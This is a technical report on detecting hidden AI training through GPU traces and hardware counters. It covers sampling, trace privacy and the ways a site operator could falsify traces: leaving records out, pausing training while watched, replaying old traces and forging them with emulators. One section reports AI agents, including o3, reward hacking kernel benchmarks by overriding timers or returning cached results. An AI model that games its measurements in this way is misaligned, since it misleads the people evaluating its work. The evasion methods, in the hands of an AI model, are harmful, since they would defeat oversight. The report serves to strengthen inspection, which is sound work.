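This works only if the two checks fail in different cases. Kimpson and colleagues warn that honest serving can have a regular cycle like training's, for example on servers that only do prefill under steady demand, or in bulk evaluation jobs. A second power reading would probably flag such a job again. A full trace could clear the job by showing complete forward passes without weight gradients.

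Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry classifier would make a good first check because it takes very few resources to run on every GPU. The inspector could then take full traces of the GPUs it flags and of a random selection of the rest. Without the random selection, an operator who learned to fool the classifier would never face a full trace.

The industrial systems also work in stages. In ARGUS, three automatic checks narrow tens of thousands of GPUs to fewer than ten before engineers open a trace. SysOM-AI raised 2,649 alerts in six months, of which 94 were confirmed problems that needed detailed study of the profiles. Both systems are designed to find slow jobs, so their success rates don't apply to hidden training. But they suggest that a fairly small team can handle the cases that remain after automatic filtering.

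#### Combine evidence over time

If the inspector watches one job all day and each five-minute window has a 1% false-alarm rate, there is a 94% chance of at least one false alarm. Kimpson and colleagues avoid this by adding up the evidence before raising an alarm:

1. They compare the window's score with 5,000 windows from simulated data centers whose main job is serving. This gives a number *p*, roughly the share of those windows that looked at least as much like training.
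2. They convert *p* into 1/(2√*p*). A window in the top 1% gives 5, while one in the middle gives about 0.7.
3. They multiply the results for all windows so far and raise an alarm if the product exceeds 1,000.

If there is no hidden run and the comparison windows are a fair match for the site, each factor averages 1, so the product has at most a 0.1% chance of ever exceeding 1,000. The inspector can therefore stop or continue at any time without increasing the false-alarm rate. In 2,000 simulated days without a hidden run, the method raised three false alarms.

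The same method could combine a series of traces from one job. Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per job, a site with 10,000 jobs would produce about ten false alarms, so the inspector would need a second check.

### How long each capture should be

The longest interval between optimizer steps determines how long a capture must be. If optimizer steps start *P* seconds apart, a capture of *L* seconds that begins at a random time will include the start of one with probability *L*/*P*, or with certainty if *L* is at least *P*. To always include a complete optimizer step, the capture must last at least *P* plus the duration of the step.

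The Llama training job described earlier took 28 seconds per step. A five-second capture would include the start of an optimizer step 18% of the time, a 20-second capture would include one 71% of the time, and a 30-second capture would always include one. Other jobs are faster, such as one of Guan and colleagues' jobs on 3,072 GPUs, which took 5 seconds per iteration. Their 20-second captures would hold about four iterations of it.

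Thirty seconds is also long enough for most serving. Wang and colleagues' 30-second captures each contained at least ten complete serving steps, with a median of more than 700. Thirty seconds is therefore a sensible default for a first capture, which only has to catch weight gradients. If the inspector finds some, they can take a longer capture to look for the optimizer step.

The follow-up may need to last minutes to capture a weight update. Training requires about six calculations per weight per token, so one update of a 70-billion-parameter model on four million tokens requires about 1.7 × 10^18 calculations. At 40% of an H200's peak speed, that takes about four seconds on 1,024 GPUs, 66 seconds on 64 and nearly nine minutes on eight. Gradient accumulation makes such long intervals between updates possible.

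An operator could use more data for each update so that the capture ends before an update occurs, but this makes training less efficient. In a standard model that Kimpson and colleagues use, the total data needed to reach a given result is proportional to *B* + *B*<sub>noise</sub>, where *B* is the amount of data per update and *B*<sub>noise</sub> is the amount beyond which larger updates bring diminishing returns. Raising *B* from *B*<sub>noise</sub> to ten times that amount therefore requires 5.5 times as much total data. The inspector should ask the operator to declare the longest interval between updates and should make the follow-up capture somewhat longer than that.

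Reinforcement learning needs a different approach because its cycles can be long. A full trace of one of INTELLECT-3's 25-minute cycles would take up 150 GB per GPU. If the job trains for a tenth of the time, the inspector could instead make 29 short captures at independent random times, with a 95% chance that at least one would fall in the training phase. The inspector could also collect ARGUS-style summaries for the whole cycle and request full traces only for the minutes when the mix of kernels changes.

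### Random, triggered and continuous captures

Random captures should be the core of an inspection, because only they let the inspector calculate the chance of missing a run. They also cause little disruption, though in synchronized training every GPU waits for the slowest, so slowing one slows them all. If tracing one GPU makes each iteration 20% longer, a 10,000-GPU job loses about 14 GPU-hours during a 30-second capture.

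Triggered captures begin when something looks unusual. EROICA starts one when the average duration of the last 50 iterations is more than 5% longer than the fastest recent iteration. An inspector might use a change in power draw, an alarm from the telemetry classifier or the arrival of new weights as triggers. Triggers save effort, but an operator who knows what they are can try to avoid setting them off, so they are better used alongside random captures than in place of them.

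Continuous recording can catch events that short captures miss. Google's *Advanced TPU optimization with XProf* (2026) describes a "flight recorder" that keeps roughly the last 90 seconds of a TPU's activity in a 2 GB memory buffer, so an engineer who notices a problem can save what has just happened. *XProf*, by Hundt, Kumar and colleagues, reports that the profiler used less than 0.28% of CPU time on TPUs and slowed GPUs by about 2.3% during heavy language model work. The profiler can also record thousands of chips in sync, which would help an inspector count the GPUs in a suspicious job.

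These methods work well together. The inspector could keep coarse readings of every GPU, take full traces at random, and use triggers to decide where to look more closely.

### Who chooses the moment, and how much warning the site gets

The inspector must choose which GPUs to sample and when, using random numbers that the operator can't predict. If the operator worries that the inspector will target commercially sensitive jobs, both sides can contribute to the random numbers so that neither controls the result.

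Sampling at unpredictable times isn't enough if the operator learns of each capture before it begins. Some reinforcement learning systems routinely switch the same GPUs between training and serving, so a short warning might give the operator time to hide training. The industrial tools all give some warning. With Dynolog, the job itself picks up the request. EROICA announces the start a few iterations ahead so that no GPU misses it, which gives ten seconds or more of warning when iterations take 3.5 to 5 seconds. Herschel sends its instructions to a program on the host, which the site operator would control.

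Shavit faced the same problem with saved copies of model weights. If the chip saved them on a schedule, the operator could swap in false weights just beforehand. He therefore proposed that the chip's built-in software interrupt the work at random moments.

A flight recorder offers another solution, because the inspector can request a trace of the last 90 seconds without giving the operator advance warning. The recorder could also save one random 30-second window per GPU each day. At 100 MB per second, that is 3 GB, less than SysOM-AI already collects. After the day ends, the inspector would randomly choose which GPUs' windows to read. The operator must not be able to edit the saved windows or tell when the recorder is saving one. Even then, a job might behave differently if it could detect the profiler.

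The agreement also needs a deadline for delivering traces and a rule for failed captures. Captures can fail without any cheating. SysOM-AI's hosts, for example, can store data for only an hour if the central service is down. But of the 101 captures that would find a 10^26 FLOP run with 95% probability, only about three would sample the run itself. An operator who could blame three failed captures on technical faults might hide the entire run. The inspector should treat a failed capture as possible training until other evidence shows what that GPU was doing at the time, and not just replace it with a capture from another GPU.

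## Limiting what a trace reveals about the model

If inspectors treat every missing trace as possible training, even an honest site operator is under pressure to hand over traces it may have good reason to keep private. A detailed trace reveals much of a model's design, which a competitor or a rival state could learn from the inspector's files. A cloud company may also have promised its customers confidentiality.

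Knowing a model's design helps attackers too. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints*, reconstructed image-recognition networks from hardware signals, then used the results to alter images slightly so that the networks would misclassify them. Their targeted attacks succeeded 75.9% of the time, compared with 14.6–25.5% for attackers who didn't know the design.

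### What five lines give away

According to AMD, when the PyTorch profiler records input shapes, it also records number formats and the data's memory layout. The table shows five simplified lines from a decode step on one GPU, each for a matrix multiplication.

| Line | Input | Weight matrix | Number of weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 64 × 4,096 | 4,096 × 6,144 | 25 million |
| 2 | 64 × 4,096 | 4,096 × 4,096 | 17 million |
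| 3 | 64 × 4,096 | 4,096 × 28,672 | 117 million |
| 4 | 64 × 14,336 | 14,336 × 4,096 | 59 million |
| 5 | 64 × 4,096 | 4,096 × 128,256 | 525 million |

If lines 1 to 4 repeat 32 times before line 5 appears, the model has 32 layers of 218 million weights each, or 7.0 billion in total. Line 5 is the vocabulary layer, which brings the total to 7.5 billion, or 8.0 billion if the model stores a separate table of the same size for its input tokens. The shapes in this example are those of Llama 3.1 8B, which does store a separate table, so 8.0 billion is correct.

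Besides size, the same lines show the batch size, which is the number of rows, 64. Line 2's input is attention's output, so the queries are 4,096 numbers wide. That leaves 2,048 of line 1's 6,144 outputs for keys and values, or 1,024 each, so four query heads share each key-value head. If several GPUs split the matrices, some of the widths are divided by the number of GPUs, which the NCCL log gives.

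Some developers publish such details. DeepSeek's *profile data*, for example, shows that the training job used sequences of about 4,000 tokens and didn't split individual matrices across GPUs. But DeepSeek had already released the model, so it had less to lose than a developer with a secret design.

### Much poorer records also identify models

Hu and colleagues identified a model's layers without kernel names or shapes. They used each kernel's duration, the amount of data it read and wrote, and how far back in the sequence its inputs came from. Their software worked like speech recognition, using the usual order of layers to correct uncertain guesses. On well-known image networks, it recovered the sequence of layers with an error rate of 2–13%. For most types of layer, its estimates of input and output size were up to 98% accurate. Adding 30% random noise to the data volumes raised the error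 rate only from 8% to 16%, so a little noise is poor protection for the model's design.

A trace can still reveal a model's architecture after the order of its kernels is removed. *InferNet* (Anwar, Weiss and colleagues, 2023) used only summary statistics for each named kernel, such as the number of calls and the average duration. Its best classifier picked the right architecture from 90 known ones every time, and was almost as accurate with just three measurements. In tests on 60 of the architectures, most classifiers given only a list of the kernels present were right 52–57% of the time. Clock speed, power and temperature gave at most 61% accuracy. Accuracy also fell to 75% or less when the training and test data came from different GPU models.

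Anwar and colleagues' method recognizes a model from a list, so unlike the five lines above, it couldn't reveal a secret new design. A competitor could still use it to learn which public model a company had adapted.

Even coarse telemetry reveals something about the model. *Energon* (2025) distinguished families of language models with an average accuracy of 89%, using power and temperature readings taken seven times a second. Heim and colleagues argue that cloud companies can classify jobs using non-confidential information they largely already have. That may be true, but these experiments suggest that an operator should check what else such readings disclose before sharing them.

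Limiting traces can also protect users' privacy. In a mixture-of-experts model, the choice of experts depends on the text. *MoEcho* (2025) found that the number of threads in one GPU kernel perfectly tracked the number of tokens sent to each expert, and used this as part of an attack on users' privacy. An operator could therefore object to sharing a detailed serving trace even if its model is public.

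### How much to remove

The operator and the inspector can agree on a less revealing record. The table lists the main choices from most to least revealing.

| What the inspector receives | Signs of training that survive | What the site still discloses | Check that the inspector loses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full trace | All | The model's design, details of the software, possibly information about users | None |
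| Trace without names | Weight-gradient shapes, gradient exchange, order of the phases | Nearly all of the model's design | Whether the kernels match the declared software |
| Trace with rounded shapes | Most weight-gradient shapes, approximate size of the gradient exchange, order | Depth and approximate size | Precise limits on speed and memory |
| Trace with hashed shapes | The pattern of the weight gradients, order | Depth, and clues to size from durations | Whether the arithmetic fits the recorded times |
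| Totals per kernel class | Share of work in weight gradients and updates | How the job divides its time | Whether the events occur in a possible order |
| Bare verdict | None that the inspector can see | When the site trains | All of them |

#### Names

The five-line calculation doesn't use names, so removing them does little to protect the model and mainly protects the operator's software, including any hand-written kernels. The inspector can no longer search for `AddmmBackward0` or a cache-write kernel, but still has the dimensions, which are better evidence of training. Removing names is a good compromise if the operator mainly wants to protect its software.

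#### Shapes

Rounding hides the exact widths that might identify a model, but not its approximate size. If the operator rounds every dimension in the example up to the next power of two, the estimate rises by only 14%, from 8.0 to 9.1 billion weights. Rounding has a larger effect on the inspector's ability to detect false records. Each rounded dimension could be almost twice the true one, so the calculated arithmetic for a multiplication could be almost eight times too high. A kernel would then have to appear eight times too fast before the inspector could be sure that its record was false.

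Hashing replaces each dimension with a code, and equal dimensions get the same code. Suppose a forward multiplication has an A × B input and a B × C weight matrix. The weight gradient is computed by multiplying a B × A matrix by an A × C matrix, so the result is B × C and has the same codes as the weight matrix. The inspector can therefore recognize the gradient without knowing the dimensions. The operator needs to generate the codes with a secret key. Layer dimensions rarely exceed a few hundred thousand, so without a key anyone could hash every candidate and see which ones match the codes.

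Even with a secret key, the durations reveal something about the model's size. If a complete decode step takes 4 milliseconds on an H200, the GPU can read at most 19 GB in that time. An ordinary model with 16-bit weights must therefore have fewer than 10 billion weights. To hide this, the operator would also have to make the recorded times less precise.

Anwar and colleagues suggest making profiler readings less precise and adding dummy work or random delays to the job. An agreement could include less precise readings. Dummy work and delays are riskier, because an inspector could easily mistake them for an attempt to disguise training.

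#### Totals and verdicts

InferNet's results suggest that totals should cover broad classes of work, such as forward multiplications, weight gradients and cache writes, rather than individual kernel names. The share of matrix arithmetic spent on weight gradients would be particularly useful, since ordinary serving computes none. Small gradients would need their own class, or low-rank fine-tuning would go undetected among the other multiplications.

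Someone still has to calculate the totals from the full trace. In *CCL-Bench 1.0*, Ding, Oh and colleagues (2026) present a shared collection of traces for comparing AI hardware and software. Contributors who can't share a trace can run the analysis themselves and submit only the results, but Ding and colleagues warn that this will "sacrifice the auditability guarantee that a trace provides". They describe removing names and blurring times as an open problem.

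A total can depend on the declaration it is meant to test, as it does in one of their tools. To measure how efficiently a job uses its GPUs, the tool estimates the job's total arithmetic from a form that the contributor fills in. It assumes six calculations per weight per token if the contributor enters "training" and two for "inference", so labeling a training job as inference would cut the estimate to a third. An inspector should require totals calculated from the shapes recorded in the trace.

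A bare verdict of "training", "serving" or "undetermined" reveals very little about the model, though a long series of verdicts would show when the site trains. The inspector has to trust whoever produced the verdict.

Removing any detail from a trace to protect the site also removes a consistency check that could expose a false trace. A full trace is harder to falsify than a verdict of "training" or "serving", because the operator has to make thousands of shapes, times and links agree instead of changing one word.

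### Penrose protects users who have no reason to lie

Penrose, which McDougall and colleagues first described in September 2025, avoids collecting full traces. It is meant to show chip designers how people use GPUs in practice without revealing what any one user runs. It works as follows:

1. Software on the user's computer identifies each kernel by a hash of its code. It turns a sequence of 10,000 kernels into a fingerprint, designed so that similar sequences have similar fingerprints.
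2. It measures one kernel in every 10,000, recording for example how heavily the kernel used the GPU's memory. It sorts the measurements into a histogram with 128 bins.
3. It encrypts the count in each bin and sends the result through Tor, a network that hides the sender's address.
4. A server adds up the histograms for each program without decrypting them. The encryption makes this possible because multiplying two encrypted counts gives the encrypted sum: Enc(*a*) × Enc(*b*) = Enc(*a* + *b*).
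5. The chip designer decrypts only the totals.

Sampling adds little error. Across 154 programs, the average error per bin was 1.12%, and bins with errors above 5% accounted for only 0.064% of running time. The system identified over 95% of programs correctly. McDougall and colleagues estimate the cost at six cents per GPU per year.

A histogram that combines matrix-unit and memory activity shows prefill and decode as separate clusters. When McDougall and colleagues ran the 405-billion-parameter Llama, the matrix units were about 60% active during prefill and 6% during decode, while memory was 22% active during prefill and 49% during decode. But the histogram doesn't show the order of the phases, so one long prefill looks the same as several short ones. Training could also be hard to distinguish from serving, because training's large multiplications resemble prefill, and its optimizer step,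 like decode, moves a lot of data with little arithmetic.

A more serious problem is that most of Penrose's assumptions fail when the profiled party is the suspect:

- **Honest participants.** McDougall and colleagues assume that everyone follows the protocol, though some may be curious about others' data. They acknowledge that a malicious user could submit false histograms. Cryptographic proofs that each histogram is valid would be too slow, they say, but newer GPUs could sign their own measurements.
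- **Popular programs.** A secret training run wouldn't be one. Developers can also add a secret value to their kernels' hashes to protect their privacy, which would make even well-known training software look unfamiliar.
- **Anonymity.** Penrose hides which user sent a histogram, while an inspector who finds training needs to know where it happened.

The encrypted addition could still help in a narrower role. Each GPU at a site could encrypt its total for weight gradients, and the inspector could decrypt only the sum for the site. This would hide individual customers' jobs from the inspector. At a site that declares only ordinary serving, any weight gradients in the sum would justify further questions, but the inspector would not know which GPUs to examine. The method also would not stop a dishonest operator from encrypting false totals.

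### Analyzing the full trace on site

Another way to reduce the conflict is to keep the full trace at the site and analyze it there. A program reads the trace and releases only a verdict and a few agreed totals. The program can look for every sign of training and run every consistency check without revealing the model's dimensions to the inspector.

Each side has to trust that program. The operator may worry that it will leak the design, perhaps by hiding information in the last digits of a total. The operator can reduce this risk by running the program on a computer with no network connection and allowing only a few rounded numbers as output. The inspector may worry that the operator will run a different program instead. Both sides can examine the source code, compile it themselves and agree on a cryptographic fingerprint of the result.

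Joint examination puts the inspector at a disadvantage because it shows the operator exactly which signs the program checks. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier missed many more training jobs when the people disguising them knew how it worked. The program should therefore rely mainly on signs that an operator can't easily remove, such as the arithmetic for weight gradients.

The inspector could use attestation to check that the agreed program is the one running. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how the hardware measures the software as it loads, then signs the measurement with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. Both sides then have to trust the manufacturer, which may be difficult for a government if the manufacturer is based in a rival country. Attestation also doesn't show whether the trace is true, since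 the agreed program can analyze a false one.

Attestation is part of confidential computing, which also encrypts a job's data. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential computing slowed well-configured serving by only about 1–3% and training on eight GPUs by 10–13%, so an honest operator might well use it for customers' jobs. But NVIDIA's tools turn off kernel tracing in this mode because a trace could leak the data that the mode protects. The analysis program can still run in a protected environment on the host's CPU, but the job it checks must run outside the GPU's confidential mode to supply a kernel trace.

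Asad and Grunseid could still follow some of the commands the host sent to the GPU, but a record of those commands doesn't replace a kernel trace. The parties to an agreement would have to forbid the confidential mode during captures, accept other evidence for jobs that use it, or persuade NVIDIA to allow a jointly approved profiler inside the protected area.

The two sides also need a way to settle disputes about a verdict. The operator could give the inspector a cryptographic fingerprint of the full trace as soon as the capture ends, and keep the trace in storage. If the inspector later questions the verdict, a few agreed experts could read the trace at the site without taking a copy. They could use the fingerprint to check that nobody had edited the trace since the capture, but not that the trace was accurate when it was captured. Even a few seconds of the trace would show them the layer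 widths, so the operator will want to keep these readings rare.

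## How a site operator could falsify a trace

A trace passes through several layers of hardware and software during capture, and the site operator controls most of them. A cryptographic fingerprint made at the end of the capture can't reveal anything the operator did before that point.

### Who controls the record

The table follows a kernel's record from the GPU to the inspector. The last column assumes that an honest cloud company runs the profiler.

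| Stage | What happens there | Site operator's control | Cloud customer's control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPU circuits | The kernel runs, and timers and hardware counters measure it | Little, without physical tampering | None |
| Firmware, the software stored on the GPU | It starts the GPU and manages its readings | Little, because the vendor signs it | None |
| Driver | It carries commands to the GPU and readings back | Full | None |
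| Profiling library, such as CUPTI | It collects the times of launches and kernels | Full | Little |
| Framework, such as PyTorch | It names the operations and adds input shapes | Full | Full, for the customer's own program |
| Trace file | The profiler writes the records to disk | Full | None |
| Transfer | The file goes to the inspector | Full | None |

The site operator can normally tamper with every stage except the first two, and the readings from those two still pass through the driver. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) states that a host with full privileges can reset, forge or suppress the GPU's counters, and that even the H100 has no built-in sealed log. The paper also considers a worse case, in which the operator has modified the firmware too.

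This is why Rahman and Tajdari limit their results to protected readings. Without that protection, they write, an adversary who controls the software "simply returns forged values".

The last column doesn't apply to customers on bare-metal machines, who control the driver too.

### What each kind of falsehood requires

| Falsehood | Where it enters | What the operator must keep consistent | Cost | What may give it away |
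| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaving things out | Profiler settings, driver or file | The GPU's busy time and the work the service delivered | Very low | Timing gaps, missing GPUs or processes |
| Behaving differently while watched | The job itself | Memory, power and requests before and after the capture | Some lost training time | Abrupt changes as the capture begins |
| Submitting an old honest trace | File or transfer | Dates, GPU identity, software versions, request logs | Storage, and a GPU to record on | The same noise in two traces |
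| Mislabeling | Source code, framework or declaration | Names, shapes and counts | Some programming | Shapes that contradict the names |
| Altering the file | File | Links between records, and the traces of other GPUs | Grows with the number of changes | Broken links, impossible speeds, disagreement between GPUs |
| Generating a trace for work never run | File | All of the above | Engineering time, plus real measurements if the times are to look right | Missing noise, or noise that doesn't match between GPUs |

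#### Leaving things out

If a GPU trains for six seconds of a 30-second capture and the operator deletes the records of that training, the trace shows six idle seconds, which is odd for a busy service. The operator could lengthen the remaining entries to fill the gap, but every decode step would then appear to take 25% longer than it should for the model being served.

If an operator omits an entire program that ran at the same time as the one left in the trace, the trace would have no such gap, but the remaining kernels would occasionally slow down for no apparent reason.

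#### Behaving differently while watched

An operator could hide training without creating false records by having the job stop training just before a capture starts and serve users until it ends. In the earlier example, a 10^26 FLOP run occupied 29,000 GPUs for 100 days, and only about three of 101 random captures would land on it. If the whole run paused five minutes during each of those three captures, it would lose 15 minutes, or about 0.01% of its running time.

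The operator needs some warning to switch the GPUs from training to serving before the trace is recorded, and a hasty switch may be visible in the trace. A server that has just started has an almost empty key-value cache, and its requests all began together instead of being at different stages, as they would be on a busy server.

#### Submitting an old honest trace

Two genuine recordings never match to the microsecond, so if two submissions contain the same long sequence of durations, one is almost certainly a copy. But the operator can avoid repeats by recording more material. One eight-GPU server could record 2,880 separate 30-second windows in a day, which would give 23,040 single-GPU traces. That is more than twice the 10,200 captures needed to find a 10^24 FLOP run in a fleet of a million GPUs.

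An operator could submit genuine serving traces recorded on other GPUs or at other times, and no check of their shapes or speeds would find a fault. The inspector needs evidence from outside the file to tie each trace to a particular GPU and time.

#### Mislabeling and altering

If an operator renames a weight-gradient kernel as a prefill kernel, the kernel's output still has the shape of the weights. To hide that, the operator also has to change the recorded shapes.

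Changing one part of a trace tends to require changing others. Training a linear layer takes three matrix multiplications, one forward and two backward. All three take the same amount of arithmetic, so recording a backward multiplication with the shape of a forward one need not imply an impossible speed. But the trace would then show three forward multiplications where one pass needs only one. To explain them, the operator would have to claim three passes, with three times as many tokens, cache writes and entries in the request log. The gradient exchange would also still appear in the traces of other GPUs. With this many changes to make, an operator may find it easier to generate the whole trace.

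### How good an invented trace could be

Engineers have built simulators and emulators to predict how a job would run on thousands of GPUs without using that many. The published accuracy of these tools gives a rough idea of how closely a forger could imitate a real trace.

An invented trace needs a believable list of operations and believable times, and the list is easier to invent. *MLCommons Chakra* (Sridharan, Badea and colleagues, 2026) describes an open trace format that companies use to share workloads when they plan hardware. Each entry has a free-text name, a type, its dependencies on other entries and, optionally, a start time and duration. Each GPU has its own trace, which can be plain JSON, and the project's tools include a generator for synthetic traces. *Flint* (2026) describes another tool, STAGE, that produces traces in this format from a description of the model and how it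 is divided among GPUs, without running the model.

A program that generates a fake trace would compute the shapes and message sizes with the same arithmetic that the inspector would use to check them, so if the program is correct, the trace will pass those checks.

#### Believable times

The most accurate training emulator here is PrismLLM, which Xi, Lao and colleagues (2026) present in *A Few GPUs, A Whole Lotta Scale*. It works in three stages:

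1. It runs the real training program for a few of the job's GPUs at a time, and records which computations and messages depend on which others.
2. It measures the durations group by group, then uses the dependencies to put all the groups on one timeline. In one test, skipping this alignment shortened the predicted step from 5.7 seconds to 5.13.
3. It runs the program on the few GPUs of interest, while other GPUs replay the messages that the rest of the job would send.

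Xi and colleagues emulated an 8,192-GPU job on 32 machines in under 80 minutes. At eight GPUs per machine, that is about 3% of the job's GPUs. An operator who can wait longer needs only two machines. The emulation runs real kernels on real GPUs, so ordinary profilers can record them.

Other tools replace more of the real work with estimates. *LM-SimBench* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them, vTrain and Calculon, on six configurations of a small language model on Huawei's Ascend chips. For serving, *LLM-Emu* (2026) describes an emulator for vLLM that takes its delays from earlier measurements of a real GPU.

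| Tool | What it needs | Error in total time | Error in the parts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PrismLLM | The real program and at least two GPU machines | 0.58% on average, 1.98% at most | Kernel durations within the natural spread; start times off by up to 3.64% of a step |
| vTrain | Kernel times from similar real runs | 1.86% | 11.6% for stages of computation; 136% for communication that doesn't overlap with computation |
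| Calculon | Formulas and hardware specifications | 8.88% | 43% for matrix operations |
| Phantora | The real program, with simulated GPUs | 12–64% | – |
| SimAI | A description of the workload | 77.2% on average | – |
| *LLM-Emu* | Several hours of GPU measurements for each setup | Up to 5.3% per request | Up to 4.8% per token |

The Phantora and SimAI figures come from Xi and colleagues, who were comparing those tools with their own system, so the figures may not show the tools at their best. The *LLM-Emu* figures cover only single machines and measure delays, not individual kernels.

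vTrain's accuracy depends heavily on the real measurements it is given. When Dong and colleagues fitted it to ten varied profiles, its error on a fixed set of eight configurations was 2.08%, compared with 11.77% when they used six less varied profiles.

#### What a small average error implies

A small error in the total can hide large errors in the parts when those errors cancel out or the parts are a small share of the total. Dong and colleagues calculate each percentage by dividing the error by the average of the predicted and measured values, so 136% means the two values differ by a factor of about five. An inspector who looked only at vTrain's step times would see almost nothing wrong, but one who looked at how long the GPUs waited for messages might notice a problem.

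Step times vary in genuine jobs too, so a forger's step times can be somewhat off without standing out. In one of Xi and colleagues' jobs, a typical step took 5.62 seconds, and real steps ranged from 0.08 seconds shorter to 0.29 seconds longer. PrismLLM's prediction of 5.70 seconds falls inside that range. Its predictions for three of four variants of the job also fell within the range of real steps. For the fourth, which kept optimizer data on the host, the prediction was 0.36 seconds too short, which put it outside the range because real steps were at most 0.24 seconds shorter than usual.

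Forged noise has to be correlated across GPUs as well as the right size. In a job described by Xi and colleagues, one server overheated, its GPU slowed down, and the whole job's step time rose from 5.63 seconds to 6.38. In real traces of such an event, kernels on the hot GPU take longer and the other GPUs wait for it at the next collective. A forger who added random noise to each GPU separately would produce slow kernels without the matching waits on the other GPUs.

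The predicted timings in a forged trace don't have to be accurate, because work that never happened has no real run to compare them with. A kernel that starts 0.2 seconds late in a five-second step looks normal by itself. An inspector can notice the error only if the timing breaks a physical limit, contradicts another record or differs from a rerun.

Inspectors should also be careful about dismissing small discrepancies, because the 10^26 FLOP run needs less than 3% of the example fleet's time. An operator could hardly train with so little time on every GPU, but could concentrate the missing time on a few GPUs. The operator could also blame missing output on the profiler's slowdown, which reached 20% in one of Xi and colleagues' jobs.

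None of these papers tests whether a trace could fool an inspector. I tentatively infer from their numbers that a state with some spare GPUs could probably produce traces that pass any inspection of the files alone, especially by recording real work. Purely simulated traces look much less convincing for now. Network traffic that matches the trace wouldn't prove much either, because Keysight's *From Traces to Test* describes test equipment that turns a Chakra trace into real traffic at 400 gigabits per second.

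### AI systems already tamper with timing code

When developers ask AI agents to write fast GPU kernels, some agents change the measurement instead of speeding up the kernel. The best-documented cases come from *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark with 235 kernel problems. Its checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total. In 134, the agent had overridden critical timing functions, such as the one that reports elapsed time. Another 100 moved work where the timer didn't measure it, and 67 saved a correct result before timing began and returned it during the test. These methods resemble ways a site operator could falsify a trace, by altering it, leaving work out of it or submitting an old one.

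*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organization METR, describes a similar case with OpenAI's model o3. When asked for a fast kernel, o3 returned the answer that the scoring program had already calculated and turned off the step that makes the timer wait for the GPU, so its kernel appeared almost infinitely fast. METR found such runs by looking for unusually high scores and then reading the runs that received them.

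Speed beyond what the hardware allows is a useful warning sign of cheating, and *SOL-ExecBench* audits any kernel that seems to reach it. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) sets the threshold 10% beyond the physical limit to allow for measurement noise. In *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues combined such limits with fixed rules and an AI reviewer in live programming competitions, and the share of cheating submissions fell from 3.45% to 0.37%.

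Some cheating still goes undetected. In one METR comparison, the search for high scores found three of five known cases, and an AI reviewer found four.

An inspector has a harder job than these evaluators. An agent wants its kernel to look fast, so it may report a speed that is physically impossible. An operator who hides training usually wants the visible job to look slower or the GPU to look idler than it was, and no physical limit rules that out. The inspector therefore needs to know how long the declared work should take, for example by rerunning it.

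In kernel benchmarking, the evaluators also own the computers. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Ascend chips, makes it a principle that the evaluator controls the measurement path. When a data center is inspected, the operator under inspection controls that path.

### Why a signature doesn't make a trace true

One common proposal is to sign the records and link them with hashes. The software computes a hash of each record together with the previous hash, so changing or deleting one record changes every hash after it. It then signs the last hash with a secret key, and the inspector can verify the signature.

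Signing a trace makes any later change detectable, but it doesn't show that the records were accurate when they were signed. If the driver has already reported six seconds of training as idle time, the software will sign the false record and the signature will still be valid.

It therefore matters where the signing happens. A signature made on the host protects only the file and the transfer. If protected circuits in the GPU sign each reading as they take it, the signature also covers everything the driver does afterward. Rahman and Tajdari ask for three protections:

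- a path for the readings that the operator can't tamper with;
- signatures from a key held in the hardware, along with a fresh random number so that the operator can't submit an old recording;
- secure boot, which lets only approved monitoring software start.

The random number helps only if the protected hardware includes it when taking the reading. If the operator's own host adds the number instead, the operator could attach today's number to last month's trace.

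Hardware protection also has limits. Monfared and colleagues write that a protected environment on the host can issue challenges and log the replies, but can't ensure that the GPU behaves correctly. They cite practical, low-cost attacks on NVIDIA's confidential computing. They also note that NVIDIA doesn't aim to defend against advanced physical attacks, but a site operator may have the machines in its own building for years. Even accurate, correctly signed readings wouldn't reveal a training job that pauses whenever it is monitored.

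Signatures are still useful. An operator that must hand over the signed hash within minutes of a capture has little time to invent a trace, and can't revise it later to fit the inspector's other evidence.

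## Checking a trace against GPU hardware counters

Software writes a trace, but circuits in the GPU update the hardware counters whenever the matrix units work or data moves, whatever the kernel is called. If an operator deletes training from a trace or relabels it as serving, the counts still include that work, and the operator has to explain them. But the inspector reads the counts through the operator's driver, so the operator can change them too unless the hardware prevents it.

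### What the counters measure and how to read them

| Reading | What it measures | What it helps to check | Easy mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matrix-unit activity | Share of clock cycles in which the matrix units are busy | Total arithmetic | Treating 50% activity as 50% of peak speed when the clock is running slowly |
| Memory activity | Share of cycles in which the memory interface is busy | Reads of weights and cache, optimizer steps | Treating it as a number of bytes |
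| Link traffic | Bytes over NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs in a server | Sizes of collectives | Forgetting traffic to other servers |
| Power | Watts that the GPU board draws | Rough total of all activity | Assuming that only arithmetic uses energy |
| GPU utilization | Share of time in which any kernel is running | Whether the GPU is idle | Assuming that 100% means busy matrix units |

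The low-overhead way to read the hardware counters is to poll NVML or DCGM about once a second. Polling gives memory activity as the share of time the memory was busy, so the inspector has to multiply it by the GPU's peak memory bandwidth to get a data rate. The GPU's name isn't enough to look up that peak. *Analytical Modeling and Optimal GPU Provisioning for Disaggregated LLM Inference* (2026) uses 3.13 TB per second for an H100, while *SLIM* (2026), a model of serving performance, uses 1.62 TB per second for its H100s. A reading of 50% would mean 1.57 TB per second with the first figure and 0.81 with the second, so the inspector should measure the peak on the GPUs at the site.

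Polling combines counts from thousands of kernels, so engineers use Nsight Compute to get counters for a single kernel. A GPU can record only a few counters at once, so the tool runs the kernel several times, restoring its inputs and collecting different counters on each pass. By default it also clears the GPU's caches between passes, which makes the kernel appear to read more from main memory than it normally does.

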